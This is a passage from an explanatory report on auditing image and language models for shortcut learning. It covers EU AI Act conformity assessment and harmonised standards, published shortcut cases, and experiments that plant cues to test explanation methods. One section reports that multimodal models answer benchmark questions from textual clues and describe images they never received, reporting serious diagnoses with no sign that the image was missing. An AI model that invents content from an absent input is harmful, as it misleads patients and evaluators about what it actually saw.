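|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or official common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
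| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

A recruitment model that had learned a shortcut could therefore reach the market without any outsider having tested it or seen its data. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess such systems, but it must first consider how well internal control is working and whether enough notified bodies are available.

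The X-ray model would get more scrutiny, since European medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess diagnostic software of this kind. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets the rules for such products. It applies Annex VII's rules on testing and on access to data and models to product assessments, and adds a review of the quality management system. It also confirms that manufacturers need not use a third party merely because a product contains a high-risk AI component, if the product law lets them rely on harmonised standards instead.

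*Annex VII* sets out how a notified body checks a system. The body first examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it then gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. It may ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only if it gives reasons for the request and has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying compliance and found them insufficient.

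This order puts outside-the-box access well ahead of white-box access. That is less of a handicap for finding the marker, because comparing scanners requires only the data. The conditions for further tests and access are a bigger problem. A notified body has to run its own tests when it is dissatisfied with the provider's, but a hidden failure by definition leaves the standard tests looking satisfactory. An inspector who has seen a clean report and a score of 90% may also struggle to explain why access to the model's parameters is necessary. The inspector's case would be stronger if the missing test at another hospital already counted as a failure to show that the data suited the intended setting.

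If the notified body finds that the training data do not meet the requirements, it must refuse the certificate, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The body also carries out periodic audits after approval and may run additional tests during them.

Changes made after the first assessment are harder to check. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, and a notified body must examine any change that could affect compliance. But a provider that retrained its model and got the same 90% score might conclude in good faith that nothing relevant had changed, and so not report that the new version relied on a different cue. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

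### Delay and the exemption for existing systems

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for regulated products. The 2026 amendment postponed them because technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. According to *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the legal publisher Legal 500, the new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished.

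The amendment also clarified an exemption for systems already on the market. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling more units afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. For an X-ray product, a first sale in July 2028 could therefore exempt later sales to private hospitals indefinitely, although medical device law would still apply.

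The exemption can make it more expensive to fix a hidden failure. Suppose the company found the marker in 2029 and rebuilt the model to ignore it. If the rebuild counted as a significant change of design, the repaired model would have to meet the full requirements, even though the flawed one could have stayed on sale without meeting them. Other laws, and the company's liability for harm, might well force it to make the repair anyway.

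Medical devices may also be exempted from some of the Act's requirements. The amendment requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product laws already give equal or better protection, so that the corresponding AI Act duties can be limited. This could apply to any of the duties in Articles 9 to 15. It is still undecided whether the X-ray company will have to meet the data duties in Article 10 or only a medical device rule that the Commission considers equivalent.

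### How harmonised standards work

Much of the Act's vague wording is deliberate, because European product laws usually set general requirements and leave technical detail to harmonised standards. As the European Commission explains, the process starts when it asks the European standards organisations for a standard. For the AI Act, two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee of experts from industry, academia and society. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews it and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, but only with the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority that doubts the company's compliance with those requirements has to disprove it.

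Because the burden of proof shifts, a company that had followed every relevant standard could point to its records, and the authority would have to find the marker or other evidence that the model fell short. Standards therefore strongly affect which checks take place. The marker would be difficult to miss if a data standard required providers to compare outcomes by scanner and hospital, but if the standard required only an account of where the data came from, the marker could go unnoticed and the model would still be presumed to conform.

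EN 18286:2026, the only standard cited so far for high-risk AI, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. It applies to organisations in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, reports that CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that a Commission decision in the Official Journal made it applicable on 14 October. A provider can now use it to claim a presumption that its quality management system is suitable, but the presumption does not cover whether its training images are representative or its model is robust.

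The standards closer to the marker were still drafts in July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists them as under development:

| Draft | Subject |
|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems |
| prEN 18283 | Measuring and managing bias |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets |
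| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment |

The Commission has also requested specifications for robustness, but none of the major European projects on the Luxembourg list has "robustness" in its title. The drafts on datasets and computer vision are probably the most relevant to an X-ray model.

The free sample of CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers the contents, scope and some of the definitions. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. It has chapters on test plans and on testing in real-world conditions. According to a note to its definition of performance, the conditions of use can significantly affect the results. The sample mentions neither shortcuts nor distribution shift, though an annex of example hazards could still include them.

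Providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, but the draft's definition of that term could limit what inspectors can demand. It covers currently accepted good practice, and not necessarily the latest experimental research. An inspector could reasonably expect testing at several hospitals, which is already accepted practice in medicine. But many automatic methods for finding unknown shortcuts are still research tools, so a provider could say that it had no duty to try them.

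A provider of high-risk biometric systems must use a notified body until harmonised standards or common specifications cover the technical requirements. Finished standards will make the rules more detailed, but they will also let a provider that applies them fully choose to assess itself, which will mean less outside checking for some companies.

### Certificates for organisations and standards for models

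Companies can already be certified against international standards, the best known of which for AI is the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Portail Qualité also lists ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the organisation, so a buyer who saw one on the X-ray company's website would learn nothing about any particular model.

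The Commission doesn't treat ISO/IEC 42001 as a substitute for the AI Act's quality management rules. It says the standard's goals and definitions don't match the Act's, which is why it asked for EN 18286. An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage its own interests and risks, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people. But both standards are about management, so replacing ISO/IEC 42001 with EN 18286 doesn't mean the model gets tested.

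Other standards do deal with models. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, including the use of formal methods to prove that a network has a stated property. It therefore has the same limits as formal verification, which would expose the marker only if an assessor chose to test for it. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers how to measure the performance of classification models, and a broader replacement is under development. Good measurement rules would stop a company from inflating its score through sloppy comparisons, but they would not have changed the marker model's 90%, which was already a sound measurement of performance at the first hospital.

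Portail Qualité also lists a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, as under development, along with guidance for designing conformity assessment schemes. A European technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), distinguishes assessing products from assessing processes, management systems, organisations and people. Certification specialists are familiar with this distinction, but buyers can easily miss it when a company advertises its AI as "certified".

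### Attempts to certify the model itself

Inspection organisations in Germany and Austria have tried to develop certification that tests models directly. In Germany, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) worked with the association of TÜV inspection companies and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute on *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022). It proposes a "certification readiness matrix" that sets the stages of a system's life against properties such as robustness, security and explainability. Experts use the matrix to record how far existing methods can audit each property at each stage. An auditor could use a well-filled matrix to choose tools for testing the X-ray model, but the matrix would not certify the model.

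TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection and certification company, has built an audit catalogue for certifying machine learning systems. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer et al., 2025) describes the catalogue, which covers software development, ethics, data privacy and the model's performance. Its central idea is what the paper calls functional trustworthiness. The developer must define the application domain, meaning the range of cases the system is for, precisely enough that someone can draw a random sample from it. An auditor then uses independently sampled data to check whether the system meets the required minimum performance, which depends on the risk.

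This is close to what the theory of testing recommends, because the domain defines which cases the guarantee covers. If the X-ray company defined its domain as patients at the first hospital, the marker model could be correctly certified as 90% accurate there. If the domain included equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, the model would score about 70% on a random sample and fall short of a required minimum of 85%. The audit would reveal this failure even if nobody knew about the marker, as long as the domain included the second hospital and the auditor sampled patients from it.

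Average accuracy over a large domain can still hide a local failure. Suppose the domain covered 100 hospitals of equal size and one used its scanners differently. The marker model's average accuracy would be 99% × 90% + 1% × 50%, or 89.6%, so it would pass comfortably. To catch the failure, the auditor would need to set a minimum accuracy for each hospital and have enough images from each to check it. That is affordable for a few hospitals but expensive for hundreds. The guarantee would also lapse if a hospital bought new scanners, so certification must include a way to detect such changes.

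Schweighofer and colleagues also report that, when they applied the catalogue, they found developers who had defined their application domains inadequately, let information leak from test data into training, neglected biases, or had no controls for drift (gradual change in the data after deployment). These conditions let shortcuts survive, so their experience suggests that a technical audit can find weaknesses a developer has overlooked. However, this evidence comes from the people who built and apply the scheme, and it doesn't show how many flaws they missed.

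### The case for process rules

Defenders of the European approach can reasonably reply that all such testing depends on records and procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that EN 18286 turns legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, helped write the standard and pressed for clear accountability requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one part of a wider suite, so it would be unfair to judge it as a stand-alone test of models.

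The defenders' best argument is that many of these records and tests would not exist without a legal duty. The Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the law partly by saying that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. If nobody can work out the reasons from the model itself, it matters more what data it learned from, who tested it and on which cases. A company that must sign its test reports also has a reason to look for problems before an inspector does. If the model fails at the second hospital, investigators can see from the documentation that every test image came from the first.

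Process rules can also require companies to share knowledge along a supply chain. Under the 2026 amendment, if another company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must generally tell that company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. The new company would then be more likely to learn about a shortcut that the original provider had found. General rules also stay current longer than technical ones. A duty to examine the data for bias can cover new methods for finding shortcuts as they become accepted practice, whereas a standard that listed today's methods might be out of date before the Commission had cited it.

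I find this persuasive as a case for having the rules, and much less so as a case for trusting the result.

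## Case studies of shortcuts found in working models

Researchers found shortcuts in image models years before the AI Act, though they had no legal duty to look for them. Nobody had planted the shortcuts, and most of the models had done well on their standard tests.

### Horses and COVID-19

In one early case, an image classifier recognised horses by a photographer's tag on the picture instead of by the animal. The held-out pictures carried the tag too. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a method for finding such cues.

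SpRAy starts from heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the model's answer. A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces them. It takes the model's score for its answer and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it, working backwards layer by layer until every pixel has a share. A few heatmaps are weak evidence, since, as Delzer and Bender point out, looking at individual predictions can't establish that a model consistently avoids a shortcut. SpRAy therefore compares many at once:

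1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the pictures of horses.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a coarse grid, so that small differences in position matter less.
3. Measure how similar each heatmap is to the others.
4. Sort the heatmaps into groups with strong similarities inside each group and weak ones between groups. This step, spectral clustering, also produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues. If the heatmaps fell into two completely separate groups, exactly two eigenvalues would be zero, so a jump after the first few suggests how many groups there are.
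5. Have a person look at each group and decide whether the model's strategy makes sense.

Delzer and Bender illustrate the result with handwritten digits. They coloured half the zeros red, and the heatmaps for zeros split into two groups, one based on colour and the other on shape. Nobody has to suspect a particular cue beforehand, but the images must contain it and the person at step 5 must recognise it as irrelevant, which is easy when the cue is a photographer's tag.

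Models that detect COVID-19 from X-rays are another well-known case. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce early in the pandemic, so developers merged small new collections with large ones from before the disease existed. Anything that distinguished the sources then also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent models appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals.

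In a cross-hospital comparison, a form of external validation, researchers score a model on held-out images from its own sources and then on images from new hospitals. A large fall in the score suggests that the model learned something about the sources, but it doesn't identify the cue, and the new patients may be harder to diagnose. Explanation methods can help identify the cue. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* reports that the cues in the COVID-19 models included side markers, annotations and image borders. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee also warned that a test on outside data is not enough to show that a model relies on signs of the disease, since the same cue may work there too.

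### Shortcuts inherited from a foundation model

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, which developers train on huge amounts of data without labels for any particular task. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar images should get similar lists. Other developers then build classifiers that use these representations, so a shortcut in the foundation model can spread to many products.

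Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model that learned by matching images to captions. They imitated an early-pandemic dataset by combining 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of which showed the disease. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP scored 88.6% on the test set, averaged over the two classes, and got every NIH image right. On the GitHub images alone it scored 75.2% and wrongly flagged about ten of the 25 images without COVID-19 (40%). That is a small sample, but these 25 were the only negative test images that could not be identified by their source alone.

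Anyone who knew the source of each image could have found the problem by calculating the score separately for each source. Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, a method that explains why a model treats two images as similar and doesn't require knowing their sources. The model computes similarity by multiplying the two images' lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, one responding to lettering and the other to lungs. If two X-rays scored 3 and 2 for lettering and 1 and 1 for lungs, their similarity would be 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and lettering would account for 6 of the 7.

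Real representations are much longer, and nobody knows in advance what each number responds to. BiLRP therefore uses LRP to trace every number back to the pixels of both images:

BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(φₖ(*x*)) ⊗ LRP(φₖ(*x*′))

Here φₖ(*x*) is the *k*-th number in the list for image *x*, and ⊗ means multiplying each pixel's share in one image by each pixel's share in the other. The researchers group pixels into patches and draw lines between the patches that contribute most to the similarity. In pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the lines joined written annotations that appeared on both images.

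The same team found shortcuts in general-purpose image models. CLIP, which also learned from captions, matched garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the picture. SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learned by matching different crops of the same picture, responded to the people in photographs of fish. Two systems for spotting manufacturing defects relied on fine-grained pixel noise. Kauffmann and colleagues then changed the images so that each cue no longer helped:

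| Model and task | Original score | Change to the images | Score after change | Score after change, with repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | 85.0% | Logo added to every picture | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, fish | 82.2% | Only pictures with people, classes rebalanced | 78.6% | not tested |
| BarlowTwins, fish | 83.1% | Only pictures with people, classes rebalanced | 75.6% | not tested |
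| D2Neighbors, defects | 0.92 | Smoother resizing | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, defects | 0.92 | Smoother resizing | 0.85 | 0.96 |

(The scores for defects are F1 scores, which combine missed defects and false alarms, with 1 as the maximum.)

The D2Neighbors result is the most worrying for an auditor. Switching to a better way of resizing images raised the share of defects the model missed from 4% to 26%.

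The falls in the truck and fish tests were modest, and an ordinary model trained with labels also lost two points on the fish. The researchers chose each change to target a cue they already knew about, so the figures measure dependence on that cue, and a typical user might see a smaller drop. But removing the parts of CLIP most responsive to text, or blurring the images before the defect detectors saw them, recovered nearly all the loss, which is good evidence that the diagnosis was right. A company building on a flawed foundation model could make such a repair only if it knew about the flaw. The AI Act's duty to pass on known limitations wouldn't help with a shortcut the original developer missed.

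### Skin cancer and counterfactual images

A heatmap can highlight a logo, but it is much less useful when the cue is spread across the whole image, like colour balance. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) therefore used counterfactual images, which are real images altered to change a model's answer, to audit five systems for distinguishing melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two were smartphone apps already available to consumers. Academic papers had reported high accuracy for this kind of system, but none of the five performed satisfactorily on the only test set known to contain none of their training images.

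For each system, the team trained image generators on two collections of skin photographs. Given a photograph, a generator produced one version that the system classed as benign and another that it classed as malignant. The team trained the generators to change only features that pushed the system's answer in the intended direction. Two dermatologists, who weren't told which version was which, independently recorded the differences. The team used their notes on thousands of images to identify which features affected each system.

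All five systems relied most on how dark the lesion was, as dermatologists do, but they also responded to the texture, hair and colour of the surrounding skin. For a system modelled on a competition winner, the dermatologists noted a pinker background in 42% of the pairs made from close-up images. The team checked this finding directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 images with a simple program. Pinker images shifted the output of one system, DeepDerm, towards "benign" and that of one of the apps, Scanoma, towards "malignant", as the counterfactuals had suggested. Lighting or camera settings can therefore affect the output, although the team did not measure how many diagnoses became wrong.

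The researchers could not check most of the other features this way, because no available tool could change one without disturbing others. The generators also mixed features together, so when darker background skin pushed the systems towards "malignant", the systems could have been responding to skin tone, lighting or both. Some of the suspicious cues may also be partly legitimate, since hair gives a clue to where on the body a lesion is, so deciding which cues were shortcuts took medical judgment.

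The audit also required the full models, and several other developers refused to provide theirs. Even a European notified body can get a model's parameters only as a last resort.

### Alzheimer's disease and the edge of the brain

Sometimes the software that prepares the images introduces the cue. Before training a model on brain scans, researchers often remove everything outside the brain, a step called skull-stripping. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested its effect in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. They used 990 scans from patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from people without it, matched by age and sex, from ADNI, a widely used American collection. A small neural network classified whole-head scans with 71.1% accuracy and skull-stripped scans with 81.6%.

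Earlier work had suggested that such preparation could change what a model learns, so Tinauer and colleagues reduced the scans to pure black and white. This removed the contrast between grey and white matter, where some signs of the disease appear, and left mainly shapes. Accuracy on the skull-stripped scans barely changed, staying between 78.1% and 81.6%. Heatmaps showed that the network relied heavily on the edge of the brain, which skull-stripping had turned into a sharp outline. In a network trained on black-and-white scans with the skull left in, SpRAy unexpectedly found a group of heatmaps that highlighted the skull.

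The researchers then tried the networks on Austrian scans:

| Training and test images | Accuracy on ADNI | Accuracy on Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Skull-stripped | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, low threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, middle threshold | 79.6% | 52.2% |

The advantage of skull-stripping shrank from more than ten points to less than one, possibly because brain volumes after skull-stripping differed systematically between the Austrian data and ADNI. The Austrian patients and healthy people also came from two separate studies, so this test may have had a spurious correlation of its own. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline is a meaningful cue, unlike a photographer's tag. The network had probably learned a crude measure of this shrinkage that was sensitive to how the software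 drew the brain's edge.

### Removing the evidence

A simpler test is to remove the evidence that a model is supposed to need. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech data, cites two earlier examples. Some COVID-19 models did just as well when researchers covered the lungs in the X-rays. Another model identified people with Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of a set of speech recordings, which suggests it was detecting differences in recording conditions. An auditor can run this test with black-box access and without suspecting a particular cue.

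Removing the images is also an easy way to test current language models that accept them. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, each with a short case description and at least one image. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. On questions from *JAMA*, its score fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%.

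These results alone don't prove that the models used shortcuts, because a case description may legitimately give away the diagnosis. The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image, and changed the answer options in various ways. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Answer options | GPT-5 with image | GPT-5 without image |
|---|---|---|
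| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Same options in a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 kept about 38% of its advantage over guessing. This remaining advantage disappeared when the wrong options were changed and the right answer was kept, which is evidence against GPT-5 having just memorised the answers. More likely, the original options contained a clue, perhaps because of how the question writers chose plausible alternatives. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% because it often refused to answer without the image, as a doctor would want it to.

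A model that can guess well without an image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model based it on the image. Gu and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the images in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. If it had ignored the images and kept giving its old answers, it could have scored at most about 17%, so it was clearly using them, though not reliably. Part of the drop may have occurred because some of the new images were harder to read.

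In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. This ratio overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. On the 175 questions above, for example, GPT-5 kept 57% of its score without the images, but only 38% of its advantage over guessing.

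In their other experiment, which is harder to discount, they took a small language model that could not process images and trained it on the text of a large set of questions about chest X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat every leading image-reading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in how people or software had written the questions, and those patterns must also have appeared in the held-out questions.

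Asadi and colleagues also found that models often described images they had never received. When Gemini 3 Pro was repeatedly asked to make a diagnosis from a missing image, it often reported serious conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore get an alarming answer with no sign that the image was missing. The models' written reasoning looked the same with and without an image, so an auditor could not use it to tell the difference. A common way to check a benchmark is to tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess, but models scored lower on this test than when the image was removed silently. An auditor who used this method could underestimate how many questions can be answered from the text alone.

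Studies from later in 2026 found the same problem in newer models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 1,116 science questions. The models answered 35.5% correctly with images. Without images, they answered 21.0% correctly and pointed out that an image was missing in only 9.2% of cases. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% from the answer options alone, 61.6% with the question text added, and 73.3% with the full input. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model scored 55.3%, and only three of the image-reading systems beat it.

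But the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which used material from real online consultations in China, images raised the scores of leading models by 14 to 20 points, nearly doubling some of them. These models can evidently use images, but a benchmark full of textual clues is a poor measure of that ability.

### Sentence structure as a cue

A model that reads only text can learn to rely on the form of a sentence instead of its meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied patterns of parts of speech, such as the adverb, verb, name, verb pattern in "Where is Paris located?" If most training questions with that pattern are about geography, a model may learn to give a geographical answer to any question that has it. In one example, a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?",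 which has the same pattern.

To test the idea, the researchers trained OLMo-2, an openly available family of language models, on sentences in which each kind of fact had its own pattern. The largest version they used, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern used for another subject. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time.

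In that experiment the researchers had created the correlation themselves. They then used tasks from a public dataset to look for the same effect in models they had not trained. In one task, the models judged whether a text was positive or negative after the researchers had replaced some words with synonyms. A version of OLMo-2 trained on this dataset scored 85% with familiar patterns and 48% with unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o result speculative because they don't know whether its training data included these tasks, which an auditor with outside-the-box access could check.

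The definition of "familiar" also makes the drop look larger. A pattern counted as familiar if the model had answered the original question correctly in that pattern, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A model that gets a question wrong will probably get it wrong again after a few synonyms are swapped in, so some of the gap would appear whatever caused the original error. OLMo-2 also scored only 15% when random words filled the familiar patterns, so the pattern alone was not enough. The first experiment is good evidence that language models can learn this shortcut, but the evidence that ordinary training produces it is much weaker.

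### Why the cases give no detection rate

These audits show that shortcuts occur without anyone planting them, and that people can find them in models that pass their tests. They don't show what share of shortcuts an audit would catch, because a shortcut that everyone misses never leads to a paper. Thirty published cases, for example, could mean that researchers caught 75% of 40 shortcuts in the models they examined, or 1% of 3,000.

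The cases also cannot show how common shortcuts are. Researchers often choose models and datasets they already suspect, such as the merged COVID-19 collections. A search that finds nothing is also less likely to be published, and may mean that the model was sound or that the method failed.

An auditor would need access to the model itself to use SpRAy, BiLRP or the skin counterfactuals. Black-box tests also found problems, but someone had to think of removing the image or changing the answer options. Measuring how often any of these methods succeeds requires experiments with planted shortcuts.

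## Experiments on whether explanation methods reveal planted shortcuts

To plant a shortcut, researchers add a cue, such as a hospital's name tag, to the training images of one class, train a model on the altered images, and confirm that it relies on the cue. Then they check whether an explanation method, or a person using one, reveals the shortcut. They also test models trained without the cue to see whether the method falsely flags them.

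The methods below work much better for confirming the tag when an auditor already suspects it than for revealing it to an auditor who suspects nothing.

### Three ways to explain an answer

Feature attribution methods divide a model's score among the parts of the input. They produce the heatmaps that SpRAy sorts into groups. *ExSum* (2022) points out that when a heatmap highlights a hospital's watermark, people tend to conclude that the model uses the watermark wherever it appears.

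Suppose a model's score for "sick" is 4 × marker + 1 × haze, where marker is 1 if the X-ray has the marker and 0 if it doesn't, and haze measures the cloudiness of the lungs. Integrated Gradients, a common attribution method, adds up each feature's effect on the score as the input changes from blank to the actual X-ray. For an X-ray with a haze of 0.5, it attributes 0.5 points to the lungs, plus 4 points to the marker if there is one. The heatmap for an unmarked X-ray therefore highlights only the lungs, as a sound model's would.

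Concept activation measures how sensitive a model is to an idea that the auditor chooses, such as "hospital tag". In TCAV, the best-known version, the auditor collects images with and without tags and records the network's internal numbers for each. A simple classifier finds the direction in which those numbers move when a tag is present. If moving the numbers in that direction increases the score for "sick", the model is sensitive to tags. TCAV can't detect sensitivity to a concept that nobody thought to test.

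The last family ranks training examples by their influence on the model's answer to a particular case. The standard formula estimates how the error on a test image *x* would change if training image *z* had slightly more weight:

*I*(*x*, *z*) = −∇ℓ(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

Here ∇ℓ shows how the error on an image changes as the model's parameters change, and *H* describes how strongly the rest of the training data constrains those parameters. A large negative result means that more weight on *z* would reduce the error on *x*. If a model relies on tags, the most influential examples for a tagged X-ray should be other tagged X-rays, but a person still has to notice what they have in common.

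### Known and unknown cues

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested all three families of explanation methods. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The planted cues were a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty.

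To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers calculated a spurious score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model had not placed in the affected class, added the cue, and measured the share that the model then moved into that class. They classified a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. The scanner-marker model would score 1. An auditor who suspects a cue can run this check with black-box access and may not need an explanation method.

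Adebayo and colleagues then used three measures of reliability:

- Known Spurious Signal Detection compares a spurious model's explanation of an image containing the cue with an ideal explanation that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
- The Cause-for-Concern Measure compares explanations from spurious and normal models on images without the cue. A high score is bad, because nothing about the spurious model's explanation would stand out.
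- The False Alarm Measure compares explanations from the two models on images with the cue. A high score is bad, because a sound model would look as if it relied on the cue.

For heatmaps, they scored visual similarity on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces an answer back through the network, has its own columns because it behaved differently from the other three attribution methods.

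| Measure | Tag: three methods | Tag: Guided Backpropagation | Blur: three methods | Blur: Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known Spurious Signal Detection | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause-for-Concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False Alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps marked the tag but not the blur. They also marked the tag when the model ignored it, so an auditor who saw a highlighted tag could not safely conclude that the model was using it. For tagged hand X-rays, normal models' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal "tag only" heatmap. On the dog photographs, the simplest method matched that ideal slightly better for normal models (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71).

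The Cause-for-Concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take them as evidence that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown cue. But on their own scale, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. This difference probably wouldn't help an auditor much, because an auditor has no normal version of the model to compare it with and doesn't know how much the heatmaps of two sound models usually differ.

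TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only legitimate medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, TCAV could not statistically distinguish the spurious models from the normal ones. It was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. The researchers also tested the segmentation step of ACE, a related method that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments. This step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

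Influence rankings responded to all three cues, including the blur, when the test image contained the cue. But they could also make a spurious model look sound. A common check on these rankings is whether the top training examples share the test image's class, and the spurious models did better on this check than the normal ones. This is expected if the cue appears in only one class, because a ranking based on the cue will then return images from that class.

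### What people did with the explanations

To test whether explanations help people, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad (which averages over noisy copies of an image), TCAV results, influential training examples, or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

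| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the spurious models without a warning, and only the TCAV group did when warned. The heatmaps may have made people a little more cautious, since the median score for spurious models was 3 with heatmaps and 4 with predictions alone. But a score of 3 would not keep a model off the market.

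Only 51 of the participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. A professional auditor with time to run follow-up tests might do better, but would still be working with heatmaps that can highlight a tag whether or not the model uses it.

The methods in this study also may require more access than an auditor has. The heatmaps and TCAV use the model's internals, which a notified body can examine only as a last resort, and influence rankings need the training data as well.

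### Information that people cannot see

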